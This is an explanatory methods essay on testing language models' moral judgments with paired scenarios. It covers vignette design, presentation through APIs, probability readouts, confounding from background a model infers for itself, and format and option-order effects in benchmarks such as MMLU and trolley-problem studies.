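# Evaluating Language Models' Moral Judgments with Paired Scenarios

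## How paired moral scenarios are put to a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To study a model's moral judgments, researchers usually describe a situation in a few sentences and ask whether an act was wrong, how wrong it was, or which of two acts was worse. With paired scenarios, they write two descriptions that differ in only one respect, give both to the model and compare its answers. Philosophers and psychologists used this technique to study human judgment for decades before anyone tried it on a machine.

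### Vignettes, and why they come in pairs

A moral vignette is a short written scenario describing an act or a choice for someone to judge. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, a methods paper for social scientists, describes how researchers systematically vary a vignette's important features and collect judgments on the versions. The number of versions grows quickly. Six features with two settings each give 2^6 = 64 vignettes, and a human respondent normally sees only a subset. A model can receive all of them, because querying a model is faster and cheaper than surveying people, as Scherrer, Shi and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), a survey of 28 language models.

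*Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral competence in language models, describes how vignettes are edited. Vignette writers keep only details with obvious moral import, describe them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", leave out incidental details such as the weather and brand names, and typically end on a forced choice. Readers also assume, as they would in conversation, that whatever remains in the text matters. A model's verdict on a vignette therefore shows how it responds once someone else has picked out the relevant facts, but is weak evidence about whether it would notice those facts in a cluttered hospital record.

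A pair of vignettes might describe a nurse, Anna, who opens a patient's file without permission. In vignette A she wants to check for a drug allergy, and in vignette B she is curious. If a model receives only B and answers that Anna acted wrongly, her curiosity may explain the verdict, but so may the missing permission, the privacy of medical files, a stricter standard for professionals, or a tendency to answer "wrong" whenever a question mentions morality. The answer to B can't distinguish among these explanations because they all predict it. Vignette A removes the curiosity and keeps the rest. If the model answers that Anna acted acceptably in A, the missing permission and the privacy of the file can't by themselves explain the verdict on B, since A contains them too.

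The philosopher James Rachels used this reasoning in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) to ask whether killing is worse than letting die. He wrote that his two cases had to be exactly alike in every other respect, since otherwise some other difference might account for the verdicts. Smith and Jones each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water, and stands by while he drowns. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight. He thought so many people believe otherwise because the killings they hear about are mostly murders, often for gain, while the cases of letting die mostly involve doctors acting out of humanity, so motive changes along with the type of act.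 Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her essay on killing, letting die and the trolley problem, describes the same method with two husbands who both want their wives dead, one of whom kills while the other only lets die.

A philosopher can test such a pair on their own judgment. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) instead reports an experiment with 18 pairs, six for each of three principles: that harmful action is worse than harmful omission, that intended harm is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Some scenarios appear in several pairs. In one, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from dropping, Dennis diverts the boxcar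 to a side track and the man falls as a side effect, and Frank pushes the man by hand. Comparing Evan with Jeff, Dennis and Frank isolates the first, second and third principles respectively. Using six pairs with different stories for each principle also guards against a result that holds for only one story, which a single pair like Rachels's cannot do.

### Contrast pairs, equivalent pairs and head-to-head choices

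Vignettes A and B form a contrast pair because they differ only in the nurse's reason, which should change the judgment. One would expect a model to judge B worse than A, but this expectation rests on the researcher's moral premise that the reason matters. Someone who holds that patient privacy allows no exceptions could consider the reason and still call both acts equally wrong, so a model that judges them the same has not necessarily ignored it.

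The scenarios in an equivalent pair differ only in details that should not change the judgment. If the nurse in vignette A is called Laura instead of Anna, the verdict should stay the same, apart from random variation. Each kind of pair can reveal failures that the other misses. A model that answered "wrong" to everything would be perfectly consistent on equivalent pairs but would miss every contrast. A model that answered at random would give different verdicts on some contrast pairs, but its inconsistent answers on equivalent pairs would show that those differences were meaningless.

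Some contrast pairs are unfinished sentences instead of questions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which looks for the internal components behind moral answers, uses 73 pairs of sentences that stop at the words "is morally". In one pair, the first sentence begins with lying to save innocent lives and the second with lying to save your public face. The researchers measure the model's predictions for the next word. They also use 32 control pairs without moral content, with unfinished sentences on subjects such as the weather in Paris, to help distinguish the model's response to moral content from its response to any change in wording.

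In a head-to-head choice, the researcher shows the model both acts and asks which is morally worse or better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. It presents two numbered situations with the instruction "Choose the situation you think is morally worse" and asks for only a number in reply. In the nurse example, one would expect the model to pick B, whether B comes first or second. For Anna and Laura, the question has no right answer. A model with no leaning would pick each nurse half the time, and a consistent preference for the first option would suggest a position effect, in which the order of the options influences the choice.

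### Separate, sequential and joint presentation

Researchers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another. A call is one such request, with no memory of any other. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the researcher's program sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for its model, Claude. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, and a researcher who wants independent calls has to avoid those options.

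In a separate presentation, each vignette gets its own call. The first call contains this text and nothing else:

> Anna, a nurse, opens a patient's file without permission, to check for a drug allergy. Is this morally acceptable or morally wrong? Answer with one word: acceptable or wrong.

The second call contains the other vignette:

> Anna, a nurse, opens a patient's file without permission, out of curiosity. Is this morally acceptable or morally wrong? Answer with one word: acceptable or wrong.

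When the model judges vignette B, its input does not mention a drug allergy. A human participant who had just read about the allergy in vignette A could not judge B without that knowledge. This is one reason "subject" needs a careful definition when the respondent is a model.

A sequential presentation puts the vignettes one after the other in the same conversation. The first message is the allergy vignette with its question, exactly as above. The model replies, perhaps with "acceptable". The researcher then sends the first message again, the reply, and a new message:

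> Here is another case. Anna, a nurse, opens a patient's file without permission, out of curiosity. Is this morally acceptable or morally wrong? Answer with one word: acceptable or wrong.

The model now judges vignette B from a text that also includes vignette A and the answer to it. Anthropic notes that developers may write the earlier replies themselves, so an experimenter can insert "acceptable" as the answer to A in one run and "wrong" in another, then see whether the verdict on B changes.

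A joint presentation shows both vignettes before the model answers anything:

> Case 1: Anna, a nurse, opens a patient's file without permission, to check for a drug allergy.
>
> Case 2: Anna, a nurse, opens a patient's file without permission, out of curiosity.
>
> Read both cases before you answer. Is each act morally acceptable or morally wrong? Answer with one word for each case, "acceptable" or "wrong", in order.

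For a head-to-head choice, the last paragraph changes to:

> Which act is morally worse? Answer with only the number 1 or 2.

Every head-to-head choice presents both cases together, but a joint presentation can also be used to get a separate verdict on each case. The model then writes its verdict on case 1 first, and that verdict is part of the text it uses to produce its verdict on case 2.

### From probabilities to an answer

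A language model generates a verdict one token at a time rather than reporting a stored one. As Wasson and colleagues explain, a model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. Given a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Within a call, this growing text is the model's only record of the exchange.

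Temperature is the setting that governs how closely the sampling follows the probabilities. If p(i) is the probability of token i at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose that for vignette B the token "wrong" has probability 0.8, "acceptable" has 0.2, and everything else is negligible. At temperature 0.5 the chance of "wrong" rises to about 0.94; at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.67. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the likeliest token every time. A model that favours "wrong" by 0.51 to 0.49 then gives the same unbroken row of answers as one that favours it by 0.99 to 0.01.

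There are two main ways to turn this process into a measurement. The first is to read the probabilities without sampling. Wasson and colleagues labelled their two situations "1" and "2" so that a single token would express the choice. The commercial services returned only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the model, so the researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. If "1" has 0.24 and "2" has 0.72, the rescaled probability of "2" is 0.72 / (0.24 + 0.72) = 0.75. Rescaling ignores the remaining 0.04, which might belong to a word such as "Both", so it is safe only when the two labels have nearly all of the probability.

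The other way is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it chooses each action. Scherrer and colleagues gave each model a situation with two possible actions, sampled repeated answers at temperature 1, and used a set of rules to map each answer to one of the actions. They worded each question six ways and sampled 10 answers per wording for ambiguous scenarios and 5 for clear ones, using a fresh context each time. They estimated the probability of an action as its share of the valid answers. When a model gave no valid answer to a wording, they entered 0.5. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean either an even split or no valid answers, and readers need the refusal rate, which Scherrer and colleagues also report, to tell which.

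*My Answer is C* (2024) treats the first-token probability and the written answer as two different measurements. They can differ because a model may open with "I" or "This" and give its verdict ten words later, or decline to give one. The first token then carries little information about the choice, even if "1" and "2" received some small probability. *My Answer is C* also mentions a third method, which computes the probability of each complete candidate answer. This helps when an answer takes several tokens, but it covers only the phrasings the researcher listed.

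Reasoning widens the gap. Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI, in its guide to reasoning models, puts the length at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the API does not show. Write r for one such stretch. The probability that the model ends on "wrong" is then

P(wrong) = Σ P(r) × P(wrong | r),

summed over all the reasoning the model might produce. Imagine that for vignette A the reasoning dwells on privacy in 70% of calls and then ends on "wrong" with probability 0.95, and that in the other 30% it dwells on the patient's safety and ends on "wrong" with probability 0.1. The overall figure is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.70. A first-token reading with reasoning switched off would give some other number, since it involves no r at all. A reading of the answer token after one particular stretch of reasoning would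 give 0.95 or 0.1. Only repeated calls, each with fresh reasoning, estimate the 0.70. Wasson and colleagues accordingly ran all five of their models with reasoning disabled and present their results as choices made before any deliberation.

For some models, researchers can no longer choose their method. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not provide next-token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow that. Researchers can still count Astra's answers, at whatever sampling settings OpenAI has chosen.

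Hidden reasoning also complicates sequential presentation. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models by default carry available reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, whereas older models carried over only the visible messages. The model's verdict on the curious nurse may then depend on its hidden reasoning about the allergy check as well as on its visible answer. A researcher can prevent this by restricting the model to reasoning from the current turn or by resending only the visible text.

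### Verdicts, ratings and free text

The prompts above elicit binary verdicts, which are easy to count but coarse. A model may answer "wrong" to both A and B even if it treats B as far worse. Repeating the question does not measure that difference in severity. If a model answers "wrong" in 60% of calls for A and 95% for B, the percentages measure how consistently each vignette draws that verdict, and even a trivial lie could draw it every time.

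Ratings measure the degree of a moral judgment directly. Cushman and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, with 1 labelled "Forbidden", 4 "Permissible" and 7 "Obligatory", and took the difference between the two ratings in a pair as the result. In the nurse pair, one would expect a higher rating for A than for B. A researcher who can read token probabilities can also compute an average rating from one call by multiplying each number on the scale by its probability and adding the results.

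In free text, the model answers in its own words. It can reply that the allergy check is acceptable only in an emergency, which a single word or number could not express. Such replies must be classified before they can be compared, whether by fixed rules, human coders or a second language model, and any of these methods can introduce errors. Readers may also mistake the model's stated reason for the cause of its verdict. A model may write that curiosity is no excuse for opening a file and still have answered "wrong" because of the words "without permission". Its verdict on the allergy vignette is better evidence of whether those words mattered than its explanation is. Cushman and colleagues kept verdicts and explanations separate with their human participants by collecting ratings of the scenarios first, and only then showing people the two scenarios of a pair side by side and asking them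 to justify the difference.

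## Whether two scenarios differ only in the feature under test

If a model judges Anna differently when she is checking for an allergy than when she is curious, a researcher can attribute the difference to her reason only if the scenarios form a controlled pair, in which nothing else that could affect the judgment changes. The researcher can check the rest of the wording by comparing the texts line by line. A reader's assumptions about the patient, the ward and the hospital's rules must also stay the same, but the texts don't state them.

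Sometimes a pair obviously differs in more than the feature under test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. Culture and language changed together, so the comparison could not show which one affected the answers.

When two scenarios differ only in the feature under test, a model can fail by reacting to a difference that should not matter, such as a character's name, or by missing one that should. If the scenarios also differ in other ways, researchers can't reliably identify either failure. The model may have changed its verdict as a sensible response to one of those other differences, or kept the same verdict because two effects cancelled out.

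### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models miss differences in meaning when the wording barely changes. They took 30 one-sentence items from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changed a few letters or words in each. For example, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded items by how ethical the acts were, from −4 to +4. Four models rated both sets, ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The researchers told both the people and the models that odd wordings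 were not errors, which makes it less likely that a model took "shave" for a misprint.

| Change to the item | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
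| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

Across all 30 items, the rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded items was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama, 0.83 for CENTAUR, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, whose new ratings therefore followed its old ones almost exactly. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the correlations for Llama and CENTAUR did not differ significantly from the one for people.

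The prisoner item is clearer evidence of a failure than the rat item. It is hard to think of a moral outlook on which freeing the rightly convicted is as admirable as freeing the innocent, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have missed the difference. On the rat item, its rating moved more than two points. It still called the traps unethical, but so would anyone who objects to killing animals. People were not a perfect standard either. On average they rated pushing a wheelchair user *into* traffic above neutral, presumably because some of them overlooked the word or imagined a harmless purpose. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, so the size of its failure is weak evidence about current models. But the method works on any model, and it reveals failures that a high correlation on familiar items would hide.

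### Added context, and what comes with it

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer measured how far models react when a dilemma gains some context. They started from the ambiguous dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had written, in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, and used GPT-4o to draft up to three variations of each. After a manual review they had 302 base scenarios. In one of them, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The four versions differ as follows:

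- The base version stops there.
- The consequentialist version adds that the killing "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas, heard on a recording.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family".

They gave these to 22 models from six developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each version 60 times in fresh sessions, ten times for each combination of three question formats and two orders of the actions. The shift for a variation is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action in that version minus the probability in the base version. For most models, the context made that choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely on average. Averaged over the models, stated consequences had the largest effect, then emotion, then relationship. GPT-5.1 shifted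 less than most, by 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationship, and turning its reasoning on changed each figure by less than 1.5 points.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario and chose an action. The share choosing to break the rule rose by 0.083 with stated consequences, 0.105 with emotional detail and 0.122 when the person in need was close to them, which is the reverse of the models' order. The human ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals for consequences (0.04 to 0.13) and relationships (0.05 to 0.19) overlap, and a repeat with other scenarios could easily reverse the two. The survey also told people to follow their gut feeling, which may have favored family ties over calculation.

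Some shifts were much larger than the averages suggest. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's judgments moderately, while some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. When a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added context changed people's judgments a great deal but barely affected the models' judgments.

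Whether a shift is a mistake depends partly on one's ethics. A utilitarian would want further deaths to count, and an impartial judge would not want "your family" to count. It also depends on whether the versions differ only in the feature under test, and those in the hostage example don't quite meet that standard. The base version never mentions further crimes, but a reader of the consequentialist version learns that the gang will probably commit them and that killing its leader may prevent them. This is new information about what the killing achieves. The recording in the emotional version is evidence that the hostages are alive and suffering. "Your family" may imply that children are present and that the reader has a duty to protect them.

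The versions also differed in length. Base scenarios averaged 36 words, compared with 46 for those with stated consequences and 49 for those with emotional detail. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they ran no control with morally irrelevant changes, such as an extra clause about the weather, so any added text might have caused part of the shift. Length can't explain the whole shift, since the relational versions averaged 38 words and still changed the answers. Changes of narrator need the same care, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that shifts in point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

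### What the model fills in

Careful editing can remove extra facts from the text. It can't remove the ones a model supplies for itself. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this undermines any experiment that presents its versions separately. They simulated shoppers, not moral judges, but their argument doesn't depend on the subject:

1. A short scenario leaves most of the situation unstated.
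2. The model's answer depends on what it takes the unstated part to be.
3. Models learn mostly from text about the world as it is, where details go together. Expensive shops, for example, charge more for everything.
4. When the researcher changes one detail, the model therefore shifts its assumptions about the others.
5. In separate calls, each version is then judged against a different background, and the difference between the answers mixes the effect of the changed detail with the effect of the background.

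Statisticians call this confounding. Repetition does not cure it, because extra calls only give a more precise estimate of the mixture.

Gui and Toubia demonstrated the problem with 40 supermarket products, from ramen to batteries. They described each one to GPT-4o-mini at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. In one set of prompts, the model filled in a blank about something that, in an experiment, the current price should not affect. As the current price rose, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired.

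In another set, the model decided whether to buy, 50 times at each price. About 1,000 people answered similar questions at randomly drawn prices, and fewer of them bought as the price went up. As the price rose, the model bought more often at first and then less often, even with the price of zero left out. The background it inferred could plausibly explain this. If a low price suggests that the milk is about to expire, cheaper milk is less attractive, and if a high price suggests that every brand is expensive, a high price puts off fewer buyers. The experiment does not prove that these inferences drove the decisions, since a model asked to fill in a blank can give a detail that played no part in its choice.

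Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They define a prompting strategy as a rule that turns each research question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. "The product is priced at $8. Do you buy it?" could stand for either of these:

- What does the customer do when someone *sets* the price to $8, whatever the shop, the season and the competition?
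- What does the customer do when the price *happens to be* $8, with everything that usually goes along with that price?

In the notation of causal inference, the answers are P(purchase | do(price = 8)) and P(purchase | price = 8). No model, however capable, can get both right if the two questions lead to the same prompt. If questions q₁ and q₂ have different correct answers a₁ and a₂ but share the prompt p, then answering p with a₁ is wrong for q₂, and answering with a₂ is wrong for q₁. A model might still always answer the question the researcher had in mind, but nothing in the prompt indicates which question that is.

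*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a condition, from Perkowski (2025), under which a biased model can still give the right difference between two versions of a scenario. Perkowski treats a model's answer as a person's answer plus an error. If the error is the same in both versions, as it could be for a model that is too severe about everything, it disappears when the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. The difference is wrong when the error favors one version, as it does when the two versions suggest different backgrounds.

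### The inference in the nurse example

Vignettes A and B suggest different circumstances that neither text mentions. In A, Anna checks the file for allergies. Nurses usually do this before giving a drug, so the patient is probably in her care, and the matter may be urgent. In B, she opens the file out of curiosity. Nurses who do this tend to look up neighbors, former partners or celebrities, and the patient may well be on another ward.

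Suppose that opening the file of a patient outside her care makes Anna's act look worse, whatever her reason. Let the probability of the verdict "wrong" be:

| | Patient in her care | Patient not in her care |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy check | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Curiosity | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In either column, replacing the allergy check with curiosity adds 0.4. That is the effect of her reason. Now suppose that the model takes the patient to be in Anna's care in 90% of the calls for A but only 20% of the calls for B. The researcher would then observe:

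- for A, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23
- for B, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84

The gap is 0.61, but about a third of it, 0.21, comes from a fact that neither vignette states. A researcher who reported that the model weighs motive at 0.61 would overstate that weight by about half. Other assumptions could instead shrink the gap and hide a real sensitivity to motive.

Some of what a reader infers from a scenario follows from the feature under test. If Anna opened the file out of curiosity, she had no clinical purpose in opening it, and the scenario can't give her one without changing her reason. Whether the patient was hers is a separate fact, because a nurse can be curious about her own patients. Only facts like this, which can be changed while her reason stays the same, confound the comparison.

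Human readers make such guesses too, which weakens part of Gui and Toubia's argument when it is applied to moral vignettes. They contrast simulated shoppers with real ones, whose purchase history predates the experiment and is unrelated to a randomly drawn price. Anna, however, is fictional to people as well as to models. Random assignment makes the groups reading each version similar on average, but the versions can still lead them to imagine different things about her ward. Sauter and Schirmer evidently saw this risk, because they told their participants not to infer details that the scenario left out.

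### Fixing the background or disclosing the design

The obvious remedy is to state the background in both versions. The researcher could add these sentences to vignettes A and B:

> The patient is on Anna's ward and in her care. The patient is awake and able to answer questions. No treatment is due today.

The new sentences specify whose patient it is, so the model no longer has to infer it, but they can also affect the verdict. "Able to answer questions" suggests that Anna could have asked about allergies, which makes the allergy check look worse than before. An added fact may also fit one version more naturally than the other. The result holds only for the background the researcher chose, which here is a case without urgency.

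Gui and Toubia ran into the same problem. When they told simulated customers that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all decide by comparing the two prices. In another test, Gui and Toubia described the simulated customers in increasing detail and compared the results with real people's choices. The average error in the probability of a purchase was 0.225 with 14 demographic facts. It fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how freely the person spends money, then rose unevenly to 0.193 as the description grew to 30 facts. They suggest that the model gave too much weight to facts that shoppers would ordinarily ignore.

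That is a reason to state only the necessary facts. To find them, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) proposes "negative control outcomes", which are questions whose answers the changed feature could not have affected. For example, Anna's reason for opening the file can't affect which ward the patient was already on. So the researcher asks, in separate calls for A and B, whether the patient is on Anna's ward. If the model answers yes far more often for A, the two versions suggest different backgrounds, and the ward is worth stating in both. In simulated surveys and longer interactions, specifying selected attributes in this way substantially reduced the drift between versions. As with the supermarket blanks, the answers show what the model would assume if asked, which may not be what it relied on for its verdict.

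Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model how the experiment works. Their usual prompt cast the model as a customer. The revised one cast it as an expert predicting what customers would do, and explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that each customer saw only one price. A random price carries no information about the shop or the expiry date. The average error for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and every model they tested improved, by 1% to over 60%.

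An error of 0.397 is still large, since the model's purchase probabilities were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The two prompts also differ in role as well as disclosure. One casts the model as a customer and the other as an expert, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of role. A prompt that cast the model as an expert without describing the randomization would have separated the two effects.

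For the nurse, a disclosure might read:

A researcher wrote one description of a nurse, a patient and a hospital, then randomly chose the nurse's reason, either checking for a drug allergy or curiosity. Nothing else in the case depends on the reason.

Vignette A or B would follow, each in a separate call. This avoids singling out the ward or the patient's condition, but it puts both reasons into every call, so the model may infer what the researcher is testing. The evidence for this method also comes from simulated purchases, which Gui and Toubia could check against real people's answers. Judgments about the nurse have no such check, unless the aim is to predict what people would say about her.

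Each remedy has its own side effects, so it makes sense to run the pair in three versions: plain, with the background stated, and with the design disclosed. If the gap is about 0.6 in all three, an assumption about the ward is unlikely to explain it. If the gap shrinks to 0.4 when the text specifies the ward, the plain pair was probably not controlled. The added sentences could also have changed how much the reason matters, and a second, differently worded background would help distinguish between these explanations.

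### Auditing a pair with human readers

Human readers can catch many of these problems before the researcher tests a model on the pair. They read the two versions side by side, without knowing which feature the researcher meant to change, and list every difference they notice. For the hostage scenario, they would probably list the further crimes and the recording. If they mention anything beyond the intended feature, the writer revises the text. The readers then say whether the difference should change the verdict, and in which direction. Writing down their answers before testing the model keeps the researcher from deciding that a difference was irrelevant only after seeing the model's responses.

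To find out what each version suggests by itself, the researcher needs two more groups of readers, because anyone who has read the versions side by side already knows both. Each group reads only one version and answers questions about what it leaves out, such as whether the patient is in Anna's care, whether the situation is urgent, and whether she could have asked someone. If 17 of 20 readers of vignette A say that the patient is in her care, and only 6 of 20 readers of vignette B do, the pair needs revision. A question about what literally happened is also worth including, to show whether readers noticed that the wheelchair went into the intersection.

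Counting tokens can reveal some unintended differences between scenarios. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reports that the two versions in its original moral pairs differed by 4.2 tokens on average, while those in a set of added non-moral pairs differed by 7.7. The versions had the same number of tokens in 64% of the moral pairs and 15% of the non-moral ones. A model might respond differently to the two sets only because one contains bigger edits. Comparisons between contrast pairs and equivalent pairs should therefore match the size of the edits as well as their subject.

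For the labels on its expanded sets, the same project used three Claude models as checkers, and an author reviewed the items they flagged plus a sample of 30 pairs. This saves a lot of work, but a model that overlooks the difference between "shame" and "shave" when judging may also overlook it when checking, so it matters that the sample lets a person look at pairs no model flagged. Human readers miss things too, and they may not assume the same things about Anna as the model does. The audit can establish that a pair is controlled for people, but finding out whether it is controlled for the model requires putting the control questions to the model itself.

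## How the order and wording of answer options change the verdict

Comparing two vignettes that differ only in the nurse's reason can still mislead, because the prompt also contains a question and a set of permitted replies, and changing those replies can change the verdict on the same scenario. An early sign of this was a strangely low score on a popular benchmark.

### Combined answers in the MMLU benchmark

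MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of 57 test tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Each question in its Moral Scenarios task presents two short scenarios, such as wearing a fake mustache to a costume party and watering a neighbor's lawn for pay, and the model must judge whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each. The four options are "wrong, wrong", "wrong, not wrong", "not wrong, wrong" and "not wrong, not wrong". The task includes only scenarios on which four out of five people agreed, yet it was among open models' worst tasks.

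A 2023 reanalysis split each question in two, so the model judged one scenario at a time and answered no or yes. Accuracy was 37% higher. Among models with 13 billion parameters, those that scored higher on the original questions did slightly worse on the single scenarios, so scores on the original task did not show which model judged better.

Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because a model that judges each scenario correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time. Random guessing is also right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. A follow-up test kept both scenarios in the question but replaced the lettered options with short statements about each scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single scenarios, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of its lost accuracy, so most of the difficulty seems to have come from translating two verdicts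 into one letter. The follow-up covered only these two models and a small sample, and the person who ran it later reported that the gap seemed to disappear for GPT-4.

### Labels and order in self-driving-car dilemmas

In the MMLU task, the format made right answers look wrong. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, so a format effect can be mistaken for a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found an example in earlier work by Takemoto, who gave language models scenarios about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car kills one group and spares another in "Case 1", and does the reverse in "Case 2". Takemoto used the models' choices to estimate how much they favored humans over pets, the young over the old, and so on.

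Oh and Demberg repeated this with 50,000 scenarios on LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its estimated preferences almost entirely reversed.

Takemoto's program distributed the groups unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2, so a model that always picked (B) wrongly appeared to have preferences. Choosing Case 1 counted as sparing the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller one in 2,086, and as sparing men in 6,249 and women in 2,126. A model that habitually chose Case 1 would therefore appear to favor larger groups and men. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, one version of the OLMo model still chose Case 2 in 99% of them, but most of its apparent preferences fell to about zero. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B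 still had consistent preferences on several dimensions, though many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

Using the balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg also counted how often a model changed its answer after a change in format:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
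| Labels trade places, scenarios stay | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios trade places, labels stay | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Three hash signs between sections | 22% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Swapping the labels and swapping the scenarios help to distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the label "Case 1". A model that favors the first position changes its choice of scenario only when the scenarios are swapped, while one that favors the label changes it after either swap. Mistral's rates of 10% for label swaps and 78% for scenario swaps fit a position effect. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice more often when "Case 2" was printed above "Case 1" than when the scenarios were swapped.

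Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. They conclude that the models cannot reason morally about such cases. This goes further than the evidence, because the format would also determine the answers of a model with no preference between the two groups. The same models were accurate and stable on scenarios without a dilemma, which suggests that format matters most when the moral considerations are closely balanced.

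### Reversed options and reworded questions

Newer models can be less sensitive to the order of answer options and still very sensitive to wording. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, retested a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers than its other models. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley from several people onto one, and asked "Should I pull the lever?", to be answered "Yes or No". Himmelreich gave four OpenAI models this prompt and three variants, 100 times each.

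Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" moved the share of "yes" answers by at most 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o's share stayed at 14%. Its share rose to 99% when the question was whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", and to 100% when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it. In the original format, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so its low score came mostly from reluctance to advise the user rather than from a belief that the lever should be left alone.

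Option order can also affect how often a model refuses to answer. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group means pushing someone to their death, o3 refused 55% of the time when the options were ordered "Yes or No" and 28% when they were ordered "No or Yes". Its share of "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%, while its share of "yes" answers barely changed. A researcher who counted only the "no" answers would report a large increase in opposition to pushing, even though the model mainly refused less often.

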